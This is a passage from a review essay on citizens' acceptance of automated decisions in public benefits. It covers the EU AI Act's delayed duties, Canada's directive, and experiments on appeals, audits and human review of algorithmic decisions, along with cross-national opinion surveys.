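That last part matters most for accountability, because it puts the supplier's secrets before a forum. In the Wisconsin case, the inquiry ended because the method was secret. But the process can be slow, and a person who wins an explanation still has to persuade somebody that the decision was wrong.

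### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more. It classes many systems as high-risk, including those that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and authorities must assign the oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authorities must also tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. These requirements don't guarantee that the oversight works in practice. The Act excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would cover the fraud score but probably not the program that compares Ingrid's income with the limit.

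Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include public benefits. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it does not. A housing office that installs its fraud program before December 2027 and makes no significant change to its design could therefore have until August 2030.

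The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervision. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), several member states had still not appointed the authorities that are supposed to supervise certain AI systems, which means that they lacked what Bovens calls a forum.

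Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act is the part most useful to an affected person. When an authority takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, she can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the right covers decisions based on a system's output, an official's signature does not remove it, though it might under the GDPR.

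Legislators did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them start in December 2027. It is doubtful whether Ingrid could use it before then. Even afterwards, it would give her a right to an explanation but not to a correction. For now, her best route is probably to object to the office and then go to an administrative court, which can overturn the suspension whether or not software was involved.

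### Canada's directive

Canada places duties on the government departments that use automated systems. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire about each system before using it and to publish the results. The answers determine which of four impact levels applies. Departments must tell people about the automation, explain decisions and inform them of any way to challenge the result. The requirements become stricter as the impact rises, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision.

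For someone refused a federal benefit, the directive has practical advantages over the European rules. Its duties apply whether or not the software learns from data, and they cover systems that only support an official's decision. The person can also look up the assessment without going to court. But the directive is a government policy, not a statute, and breaches are handled mainly by another part of the same government. It also doesn't cover provinces and cities, which run many of the services people depend on.

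### Do people prefer a system that works?

In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) tested whether people would give up transparency or stakeholder involvement for better results. For example, a government might have to choose between a more effective system that outsiders cannot inspect and a less effective one that they can. People cared more about effectiveness than about either transparency or stakeholder involvement.

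This result concerns transparency and involvement, both of which Bovens distinguishes from accountability, so it doesn't show that citizens care little about accountability. A person may not want to read about a system's data or help design it, but still insist that a court can overturn its mistakes. As in König and Weißmüller's study of civil servants, the result also depends on how much the options differed.

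People may also value effectiveness for different reasons. Ruth, who was glad to get a refusal in two days, benefits personally from an office that works well. Another citizen might want an effective system because it saves public money. Since people were judging systems and not refusals of their own, the finding probably applies more to whether they approve of automation in government than to whether they would accept a decision about themselves.

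### Appeals, audits and a missing signature

A right of appeal is closer to Bovens's definition of accountability, because somebody has to reconsider the decision and can change it. Procedural fairness theory predicts that appeals should raise acceptance, since they give people a say and a way to correct errors.

The evidence on whether accountability raises acceptance is mixed. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, presented 267 people with a loan decision and varied, among other things, whether the applicant could contest it. People considered the procedure fairer when the applicant could. Explanations instead affected how fair people found the information the applicant received. This suggests that an office cannot make up for the lack of an appeal by explaining its decisions better.

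In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against automated decisions to remove content from social media. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Many people used their appeal to object to the automation itself or to the purpose of removing content.

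The two experiments may have produced different results because people in the loan study judged a procedure from the outside, while those in the social media study wrote appeals. People may value an appeal more before they have had to use one. The platform also reviewed its own decisions, unlike a court. An internal objection to the housing office has the same weakness, and Ingrid might expect more from an independent tribunal.

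In the UK experiment from 2025, people trusted the government less after reading that citizens could no longer challenge decisions. But nobody in the experiment read about an appeal that worked. People may resent losing a right without being much impressed when they have it, so this result doesn't show how much approval a government would gain by improving its appeals.

Audits have had better results, at least in one indirect test. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people about labels that certify an audited AI system as trustworthy. The labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. However, people reacted to the label and could not judge the audit behind it. An authority might therefore gain approval from a weak audit as easily as from a strong one, as with the empty sentence about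 "applicable regulations" in the German refusal letters. The survey also measured willingness to use AI, which is different from willingness to let the state make decisions with it.

The effect of naming a responsible person is even harder to isolate. Respondents in Henning and Langenbach's experiment found refusals signed by an official called Meyer fairer than unsigned automated ones. They may have preferred a human decision, or they may have liked knowing whom to write to. A third version, in which software decided and Meyer signed as the person responsible, would have separated these explanations. Authorities could also adopt this arrangement at little cost, although naming an official means little if that person cannot explain or change the decision.

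### Can accountability replace trust?

König expects accountability to matter most when people do not trust a system. To test this interaction, a study has to measure people's trust first and then vary the safeguard. For example, if the option to appeal raised acceptance of an automated decision from 30 to 50 per cent among distrustful people but only from 70 to 75 per cent among trusting people, the result would match König's prediction. If it instead added 2 points among the distrustful and 10 among the trusting, accountability would be reinforcing trust rather than replacing it.

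None of the experiments on appeals and labels described above settles this. Labels had a larger effect when the stakes were high, which loosely fits König's idea because people have more reason to want protection when they can lose more. But high stakes and low trust are different conditions. Trusting people may also show a small effect because most of them already accept the decision.

Accountability probably can't substitute for trust for everyone, because a safeguard only reassures people who believe in it. Someone who thinks the government lies about its software may assume that it also controls the auditor. The title of the social media study, a quotation from a participant, expresses the same kind of resignation. In that case, accountability only shifts the need for trust from the housing office to a court, an ombudsman or an auditor. The option to appeal could help a great deal where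 people distrust a particular agency but respect the courts, but it may do little for people who distrust the whole state until they have seen somebody win an appeal.

Accountability would still be necessary even if people were just as satisfied with trust in its place. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a software company whose chief executive has better principles than the government. Her product ignores some of the government's instructions, and the community is better off for it. Loi and Spielkamp still object, because citizens would be living under a benign technocracy instead of governing themselves. On this view, a public authority owes people answers even if they don't want them and even if the answers don't lead to better decisions. Someone who values democracy only for its results will find this less persuasive.

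### Correcting one refusal or all of them

An appeal and an audit should affect the two kinds of acceptance differently. Being able to appeal protects Ingrid against a mistake in her own case, so it might make her more willing to let software decide her claim. It offers less to Omar, who accepts the software for himself but worries about older neighbours who would not know how to object. If an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 50 of them appeal successfully, the other 950 still go without the money.

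An auditor who examined a sample of refusals could find the error behind all 1,000. That should matter more to people who judge automation by its effects on society. Both safeguards may fail to persuade those who object on principle. Piet, for example, wants a person to read each file before the office refuses anyone, and an appeal happens only after the refusal.

These predictions come from König's framework, and the experiments on appeals and labels did not measure both kinds of acceptance in the same people. A researcher could test the predictions by describing one benefit system in four versions, with an appeal, an audit, both or neither, and asking each respondent separately whether she would accept it for her own claim and for use across the country. The description would have to include what happens after the audit, because Omar's neighbours would gain from it without writing a letter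 only if someone could make the office pay them what it owed.

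## Does keeping a human in the decision help?

Appeals and audits begin after a refusal. A housing office could also have an official review the software's decision in each case before the tenant hears about it, as Piet wants. European and Canadian rules require some form of this review for many important decisions. Computer scientists call it keeping a "human in the loop".

Keeping an official involved might make people more willing to accept automated decisions, and it might also improve the decisions. The evidence that an official's presence reassures people is fairly good, but there is less evidence that officials catch the software's mistakes, and it is less consistent.

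### What people want the official to do

People who are sceptical of AI in government may still want it to have a role. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies of UK respondents, who wanted AI to carry considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and to advise these people instead of deciding alone. They thought AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological charge. But politicians and citizens rarely rule on individual claims, so these answers probably apply more to policy choices than to cases like Ingrid's rent subsidy.

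Interviews also suggest that keeping a human in the decision helps. For *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services*, Schmager, Grøder and colleagues (2024) showed 20 people in Norway a prototype of an AI-based welfare service. The interviewees were generally positive, partly because they already trusted their government and partly because humans would stay in the loop.

A promise of human involvement may be enough to raise trust. Naomi Aoki tested such a promise in an online experiment in Japan, published in 2021, about using AI to plan nursing care. Respondents trusted the use of AI more when they read that humans would remain in the decision loop. But a care office could make that promise without anyone reviewing the plans, so it matters how much involvement people expect.

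### Four ways to divide the work

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, directly varied how much of the work humans did. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each respondent read descriptions of three decisions in random order: whether the police should search everyone in a small part of a city for weapons, whether a school should admit an applicant, and where an immigration authority should send a refugee. Each decision depended on a prediction, such as the refugee's chance of finding work.

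Each respondent saw one of four divisions of labour, the same one in all three cases. In the first version, an official did everything. In the second, an algorithm analysed each case, and the official always did her own analysis as well. In the third, she usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes did her own analysis. The official had the final say in the first three versions. In the fourth, the algorithm decided and nobody could override it. Respondents rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome of any case.

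| Who does the work | Police searches | School places | Refugee placement | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, and official always checks | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, and official sometimes checks | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People rated the algorithm alone as the least fair, though still above the middle of the scale. Having an official check some cases raised the rating by 0.20 points, which closed most of the 0.25-point gap to an official working alone. Having the official check every case added another 0.36 points. People therefore rated more thorough work as fairer, but on average they considered an official who usually just followed the algorithm about as fair as one who had no algorithm.

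Respondents expected the procedure with a full human check to be the most accurate, which was part of its appeal. But their dislike of using the algorithm alone hardly changed when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for expected accuracy. People seem to want a person involved for some other reason too, perhaps so that somebody treats the case as more than a set of data.

Who the person is also matters. In the police case, an official alone scored no better than the algorithm alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020 had made people trust American police officers less. Omar, whose former caseworker asked intrusive questions about his divorce, might likewise distrust the housing office.

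### For oneself and for everyone

The same survey came close to the direct test that König's framework lacks. Respondents rated how much they would want the procedure used in a case that concerned them personally, and how much for the general public. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that these preferences did not seem to differ.

This counts somewhat against the framework. If the amount of human work affects delegation acceptance and societal acceptance equally, a government learns little on this point by asking about them separately. But the two questions came consecutively, in nearly the same words, which encourages people to repeat their answer. The question about the public also concerned a single procedure, such as school admissions, rather than the spread of algorithms through government. And similar averages can hide people who disagree in opposite directions, as Ingrid and Omar do.

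### What people would trade for an official

People may like having an official involved but still accept a system without one if it offers something they value more. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, tested this with a conjoint experiment on 2,143 members of a UK online panel. Respondents chose between pairs of systems for deciding on work visas, and then between pairs for residents' parking permits. For parking, half read that the council had little discretion because permits depended on location, and the other half read that it had a lot because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities.

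The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability that people chose a system.

| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
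| Human share of the decision is 25%, not zero | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share is 50%, not zero | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share is 75%, not zero | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy, cost and the right to appeal all mattered more than the degree of human involvement. Only one effect of human involvement on acceptance was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In visa decisions, a 75 per cent human share raised acceptance by 4 points. Horvath and colleagues conclude that more human involvement raised acceptance in two of the three tasks, which goes further than these results support. Human involvement affected fairness ratings even less.

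Where the council had a lot of discretion, respondents seemed to prefer a human share of only 25 per cent. If this result isn't due to chance, they may have feared that an official who could decide whose needs were real would show favouritism.

Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make up for other faults, so that people would mind an inaccurate algorithm or the lack of an appeal less if an official did more of the work. They found little evidence of this. Of the 66 such combinations they tested, only one was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level: people were less put off by an expensive parking permit when officials did most of the deciding. Chance alone would produce about three such results.

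The wording probably made the effect of human involvement look smaller than it is. Every system description included an administrator who "processes the application", even when the algorithm made 100 per cent of the decision, so respondents never saw a system without a person in it. It's also hard to imagine what a quarter of a decision would be. A respondent might picture an official who reads every fourth file, or one who reads all of them quickly.

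### When a brief look is enough

If people value an official's presence more than her effort, a short review should satisfy them. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, found this in court decisions. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. They thought the algorithm less fair than the human, but human review eliminated the difference, even when the scrutiny was minimal.

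The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. NJB's seminar announcement *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* adds that Black participants saw a smaller difference between human and algorithm to begin with. People who have less confidence in human judges may benefit less from having one involved.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which an authority can make a flawed algorithm seem legitimate by adding nominal oversight. The evidence is from courts, and people may expect more care from a judge than from a benefits clerk. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's survey, an occasional human check helped less for school places, closing only about a third of the gap between the algorithm alone and the official alone.

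In all the versions with a human reviewer, the reviewer could overrule the algorithm. A more charitable reading of these answers is that people may reasonably value this power even if she seldom uses it, as they value a fire extinguisher they never use. To separate the effect of her power from that of her effort, researchers would have to describe an official who reads every file carefully but cannot change the result. If people rated her no higher than the algorithm alone, that would mean they care about the power to overrule.

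That power is worth little to Ingrid, however, if the official never notices that something is wrong.

### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green doubts that keeping a human in the decision helps. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee such systems. Some prohibit or restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies still make it easier for governments to adopt faulty software, because an official appears to be checking it. When something goes wrong, that official can be blamed instead of the people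 who chose the system.

It is not enough for a reviewer to catch some errors, because she can also introduce new ones. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct decisions that she wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

Suppose the housing office's software issues 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 but also reverses 38 of the 950 correct refusals, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 68. The office might still prefer this outcome, because wrongly refusing a tenant can do more harm than wrongly paying one, but it would need these figures to decide.

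Reviewers can miss errors in two well-known ways. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on software even when there are other signs that it is wrong, so an official with this bias adds no protection. Selective adherence means following the software's advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it otherwise, which adds the official's own prejudice to the decision.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three Dutch experiments on how people follow advice from algorithms and human experts. In the first, with 605 participants, people did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this but also found selective adherence, meaning that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being decided on. This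 effect did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, officials might become less alert once the scandal is no longer in the news.

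These results suggest that people don't defer to a machine more than they would to an expert, but they could still defer too much to both. A housing official who receives 50 recommendations a day may accept nearly all of them because disagreeing takes longer.

Other experiments found that human corrections can be biased. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed in 2019 that people were more likely to depart from an algorithm's bail recommendation when doing so hurt Black defendants or helped white ones. Similarly, Selten and colleagues found that Dutch police officers followed advice that agreed with their own judgment. When an official uses software to confirm what she already thinks, she and the software are poor checks on each other.

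### Tests with real decisions

Research on officials at work, most of it about courts, gives a more mixed answer. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes the literature on AI and judicial decisions as large and fast-growing but still split across computer science, economics, law, criminology and psychology, which makes its findings hard to combine.

In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding on bail saw an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases and not in others. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail. They also found that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, so keeping a human in the decision was worthwhile there.

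Child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides the best evidence that officials can catch a machine's errors. Staff who take calls about possible abuse or neglect see a risk score that helps them decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores in some cases. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the machine's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

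The call staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score looked strange. A housing official who sees only the words "income above limit" has nothing to check them against. Green's conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms therefore seems too general, though he is right that a rule requiring oversight doesn't create the conditions for it.

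### The Avola register entry

A Dutch city uses a business rule engine called Avola to help caseworkers judge whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies fixed rules and does not learn from data. The city's algorithm register lists it among 18 systems in use. The city shares the national register's goals of increasing trust in government and making it easier for the public to keep a check on government. According to the city's entry, Avola makes no decisions automatically, and a caseworker always has the final say.

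*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined how that safeguard could fail. It used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from industrial safety engineering that traces accidents to failures of control as well as to broken parts. The analyst first names the loss to prevent, here the wrongful denial of benefits. The next steps are to map who controls whom and who reports to whom, identify actions that could be unsafe, and work out how they could combine to cause the loss.

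The researchers worked with four municipal staff, two people from the municipal ombudsman and two from civil society organisations. Six of them marked up a map of the system, adding people and institutions that the register left out. One of the scenarios that followed is about the caseworker:

1. A government database contains an out-of-date record, because the claimant failed to report a change or a server failed.
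2. Avola applies the legal rules to this record and recommends a refusal.
3. The caseworker believes that Avola simply implements the law, so she doesn't question the result.
4. The claimant loses a benefit to which she is entitled.

This sequence can happen without a biased model or a mistake in the code. The caseworker's confidence is understandable, since fixed rules avoid many problems that affect learned models. But the rules are only as good as the data they receive, and the register's assurance does not cover whether she checks that data.

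A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers might be short of time, and those who disagree with Avola might have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to examine. If agreeing requires no justification, a busy caseworker has a good reason to agree.

Later safeguards could fail as well. Staff told the researchers that complaints go to the caseworker handling the case, who may be the person who missed the error. The city did not track error rates. Its impact assessment, which the register mentioned but did not publish, described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without an error rate, an ombudsman could not tell whether one claimant's complaint was part of a pattern, and a civil society organisation would struggle to prove a fault in court.

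De Troya and colleagues constructed these scenarios by reasoning and did not observe any of them happening. They found no evidence of rights violations in the impact assessment, and no caseworkers, claimants or developers took part in the study. The study therefore shows that the register's statement could be true whether caseworkers catch every error or none, but not which is closer to the truth. The city could find out by counting how often caseworkers overrule Avola and how often they were right to do so.

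One member of the ombudsman's staff noted that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. Even a caseworker who never finds an error might listen to a claimant, explain the refusal or notice that she needs other help. This is a useful service, but an office shouldn't describe it as a check on the software.

### A reviewer in name only

If the public is nearly as satisfied with a quick glance by a human as with a full review, an office has an incentive to choose the glance. Suppose it sends 10,000 refusals a year. A 15-minute review of each takes 2,500 hours, while a 30-second glance takes about 83. The glance saves more than 2,400 hours but removes most of the protection that a review provides. This can happen without bad faith if managers raise the number of files per day until staff no longer have time to read them.

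A cursory check by an official can also do harm, because Ingrid may not bother to appeal if she believes that someone has checked her refusal. The empty reasons in the German letters could also discourage appeals.

Public pressure might lead officials to review cases properly if people could tell a proper review from a glance. The American respondents gave higher fairness ratings when the official always did her own analysis than when she did so only sometimes, but the researchers had told them which she did. A real claimant has only the office's description, and "an official takes the final decision" is true whether the official reviews the case properly or only glances at it.

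Defenders of human review can reply that all this is an argument only against bad review. An official with time, information and authority might do much better, as the staff in Allegheny County did with information and at least limited authority.

In Ingrid's case, the official needs enough time to open her file. The official also needs information about Ingrid's income over the past year, so that last month's 2,060 euros looks odd beside eleven months of about 1,500. Finally, the official needs the authority to act on what she notices, which means that her manager must not penalize her for disagreeing with the software and the law must allow her to do something about it. If only last month's income counts under the statute, even the most careful official will still have to refuse.

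Unlike an appeal, this kind of review happens without anyone having to ask for it, so it could protect Omar's older neighbours, who would never write a letter of objection. But it removes much of the reason for automating. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that the version people liked best doesn't replace any human work, since the official analyses every case herself. An office could reduce this work by reviewing only refusals, or only those where the income is close to the limit or far from the tenant's usual income. It would then miss errors in the cases it didn't select.

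Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, even when the reviewer is well equipped. The public would then review the proposal. Placing the burden of proof on agencies is sensible, although it could delay software that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace.

Such evidence would not be hard to collect. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray display. A housing office could similarly slip invented files with known errors into its reviewers' work and record how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly change. It could publish both figures in the algorithm register, next to the statement that an official has the final say.

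## What shapes acceptance of automation across government?

Opinion surveys come closer than most experiments to asking whether people want automation throughout government, although they usually ask in general terms.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, surveyed online panels in the UK and Japan in November 2024. They asked respondents how far they would support "AI performing simple routine tasks in public administration" over the next few years, and then asked the same about complex tasks. Answers ran from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely). The analysis covers the 987 UK and 2,157 Japanese respondents who answered every question it uses.

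| Average support | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks | 2.23 | 2.75 |

Pickering and colleagues describe people in the UK and Japan as relatively open to AI in routine administration. That is a generous reading, since only one of the four averages is above the midpoint of the scale, and only slightly. UK answers varied more than Japanese ones, so the UK respondents include some firm supporters despite their lower averages.

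They also describe the Japanese as more cautious, particularly about fairness and data privacy, but their figures don't support this. Japanese respondents agreed less than British ones that AI scares them (4.42 against 4.88 on a seven-point scale), and the analysis includes no question on fairness or privacy. Some of the gap in support may come from the samples, because a different company ran each panel and the Japanese one included nobody over 79. People in different countries may also use a five-point scale differently.

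In König's terms, these answers are about societal acceptance, because they concern administration as a whole and respondents didn't have to imagine a decision about themselves. But the survey introduced both tasks as uses of AI "in politics", which may have made people think of ministers more than of a benefits office. The questions are similar to those in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2023), a German survey that found people sceptical overall about AI in politics and treated simple and complex administrative tasks as one category.

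### What counts as a simple task?

Support was 0.49 points lower for complex tasks than for simple ones in the UK, and 0.33 points lower in Japan. The survey did not define "simple" or "complex", so it is hard to say what people were objecting to. When asked about simple tasks, one respondent may have thought of booking appointments and another of refusing a benefit.

Ingrid's refusal involved a very simple task, comparing one month's income with a limit of 2,000 euros. Deciding whether to waive a repayment because of hardship is complex, but it may involve a small sum. People who oppose AI for complex tasks might be worried about discretion, high stakes, or software making more mistakes on difficult work. A government that relied on this survey to automate every "simple" task could find that people had never meant to approve of automated refusals.

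The order of the questions may also have widened the gap. Everyone rated simple tasks first and complex tasks immediately afterwards, which encourages people to compare the two. Pickering and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Alex Ingrams and others in which people were sceptical of AI in government, but not necessarily more so for complex tasks.

Pickering and colleagues recommend that governments begin by automating routine tasks and let visible successes build support for more automation. Starting with routine tasks is a reasonable way to limit the damage from early mistakes, but their survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show that success would change anyone's mind. In Margalit and Raviv's study, workers hardly changed their views of AI in public policy after working for an "AI boss".

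### Trust, benefit and fear

Pickering and colleagues also asked people, on seven-point scales, how much they trusted the government and how much they agreed that AI has many beneficial applications, that they know how it can help them, and that it scares them. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much support differs between people who answer one question differently but the others similarly. The table shows the difference in support, on the five-point scale, that goes with a one-point higher answer.

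| One point higher on | UK, simple | UK, complex | Japan, simple | Japan, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, ignoring views of AI | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Trust in government, among people with similar views of AI | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| AI has many benefits | +0.36 | +0.23 | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| I know how AI can help me | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| AI scares me | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

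Belief in AI's benefits had the strongest link with support in every column. Between two otherwise similar British respondents, a three-point difference in that belief would go with a difference of about 1.1 points in support for automating simple tasks, while a three-point difference in trust in government would go with about 0.2 points. Fear mattered more in the UK than in Japan.

Trust in government predicts support less consistently than Pickering and colleagues conclude. Once their analysis accounts for views of AI, all four estimates of this link shrink, and the UK estimate for complex tasks could be due to chance. When they compared people who supported at least one of the two uses with those who supported neither, again accounting for views of AI, trust in government had no clear link to support in either country.

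Trust may still be important. People who trust the government may be more willing to believe its claims about AI, and that belief may lead them to support its plans. Trust would then be the original cause, and the first row of the table would be the better estimate of its effect. Alternatively, some people may be optimistic in general, so they trust the government, expect good things from AI and support its use. Raising their trust in government might then have no effect on their support for AI. Both explanations would produce the same survey answers, so the correlations can't show which is true.

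Cause and effect could also be reversed, since someone who already likes the idea of faster tax refunds through AI may for that reason agree that AI has many benefits. The two questions are also so similar that a strong correlation between them is not very surprising. A campaign advertising AI's benefits might therefore increase acceptance much less than one would expect from the table.

In both countries, graduates were more supportive and women less so, though both differences shrank when the analysis included views of AI. Right-leaning respondents were slightly more supportive in the UK, while in Japan willingness to take risks mattered more. The researchers recruited everyone online, which probably left out many people who dislike technology or have trouble with it, such as Omar's older neighbours, who struggle with the housing office's website.

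Officials may misjudge public opinion if they go by their own views. A 2025 paper by Broderstad, Arnesen and Johannesson, described on the Norwegian research page *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, compared citizens, elected representatives and administrators. Citizens were the most sceptical of AI in the public sector and reported knowing the least about it. The software is therefore chosen by people who view it more favourably than the citizens it affects. More knowledge might narrow that gap, but administrators may also be more positive because AI could save them work.

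### Estonia, Germany and Sweden

National differences look less stable when a survey describes particular systems. Kaun and colleagues (2024), in *Automation scenarios*, questioned 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden in late 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. In one scenario, an employment service uses a 20-item questionnaire to score job seekers and sort them into groups that get different training and support. In another, software estimates a child's risk of harm at home, and a high score triggers a visit and an interview with social workers. People responded to three statements about each scenario, and the researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 4.

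| Average attitude | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Assessing risk to children | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |

Germans were more positive than Estonians or Swedes about using automation to sort job seekers, but less positive about using it to assess children. Kaun and colleagues chose these countries because their welfare states differ and because Estonia and Sweden had digitalised government further than Germany. If familiarity with digital government made people more accepting, Germans should have been the least positive about both uses. The differences between countries were also small by the researchers' own measure.

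The differences between the scenarios were larger. In all three countries, people were more positive about the system that assessed risk to children, by between 0.3 and 0.6 points, although judging whether a child is in danger is hardly simpler than sorting job seekers. The comparison is rough because the statements may not have been equally easy to agree with. But it fits the idea that people consider what a system is for and what its scores lead to. A high risk score leads to a visit from a social worker, who may find that nothing is wrong, while a job seeker's score determines what help she gets. Many people would also accept some mistakes to protect a child.

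This makes it risky to treat answers to a general question about "AI in public administration" as a measure of national opinion. A Swede could approve of one system and reject the other, and her answer would depend on which one she thought of.

### Does the authority matter more than the system?

König suspects that a system's performance matters most when people judge its design, while trust in the organisation using it may matter more when they judge its adoption. If so, a government could improve its software and still fail to persuade people that the software should be used more widely.

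Experiments in which people compare designs support the first half of the claim. In one by Horvath and colleagues, accuracy strongly affected people's choices. However, that experiment did not vary which authority ran the system for a given task, so it could not compare the effect of trust in the authority with that of accuracy. The format also shows two accuracy figures side by side, which makes them hard to ignore. The three studies König cites for the second half used other formats, so the contrast might come from the methods and not from how people think.

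Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, surveyed 2,661 people in Germany about software that predicts either burglaries for the police or skin cancer. Half of each group saw versions that caught 5 to 15 per cent of cases, and the other half saw versions that caught 85 to 95 per cent. The higher accuracy raised support for using the software by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

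Trust in the responsible institutions had a larger coefficient, between 0.11 and 0.17. For the police software, these institutions were parliament, the courts, the police and the public administration. The personal importance of security or health had a coefficient of 0.17 to 0.19, and dislike of technology had the strongest link, at −0.40 to −0.61.

These figures aren't directly comparable, although they make trust look several times as important as performance. The coefficient for trust is the difference in support between someone with no trust and someone with complete trust, and few people are at either end. In the police survey, the standard deviation of trust, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average, was 0.23. Someone one standard deviation above the average would be about 0.03 more supportive than someone with average trust (0.12 × 0.23), which is as much as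 the whole effect of performance. Comparing people one standard deviation above the average with people one below it gives about 0.06, so trust still has a larger effect than performance, but not by much.

Wenzelburger and colleagues also note that only the effect of performance is causal, because they assigned only performance at random. They suspect that performance had so little effect because respondents did not know what a good detection rate would be. Many respondents also spent too little time on the introduction to take it in fully, so a low detection rate was less likely to put them off.

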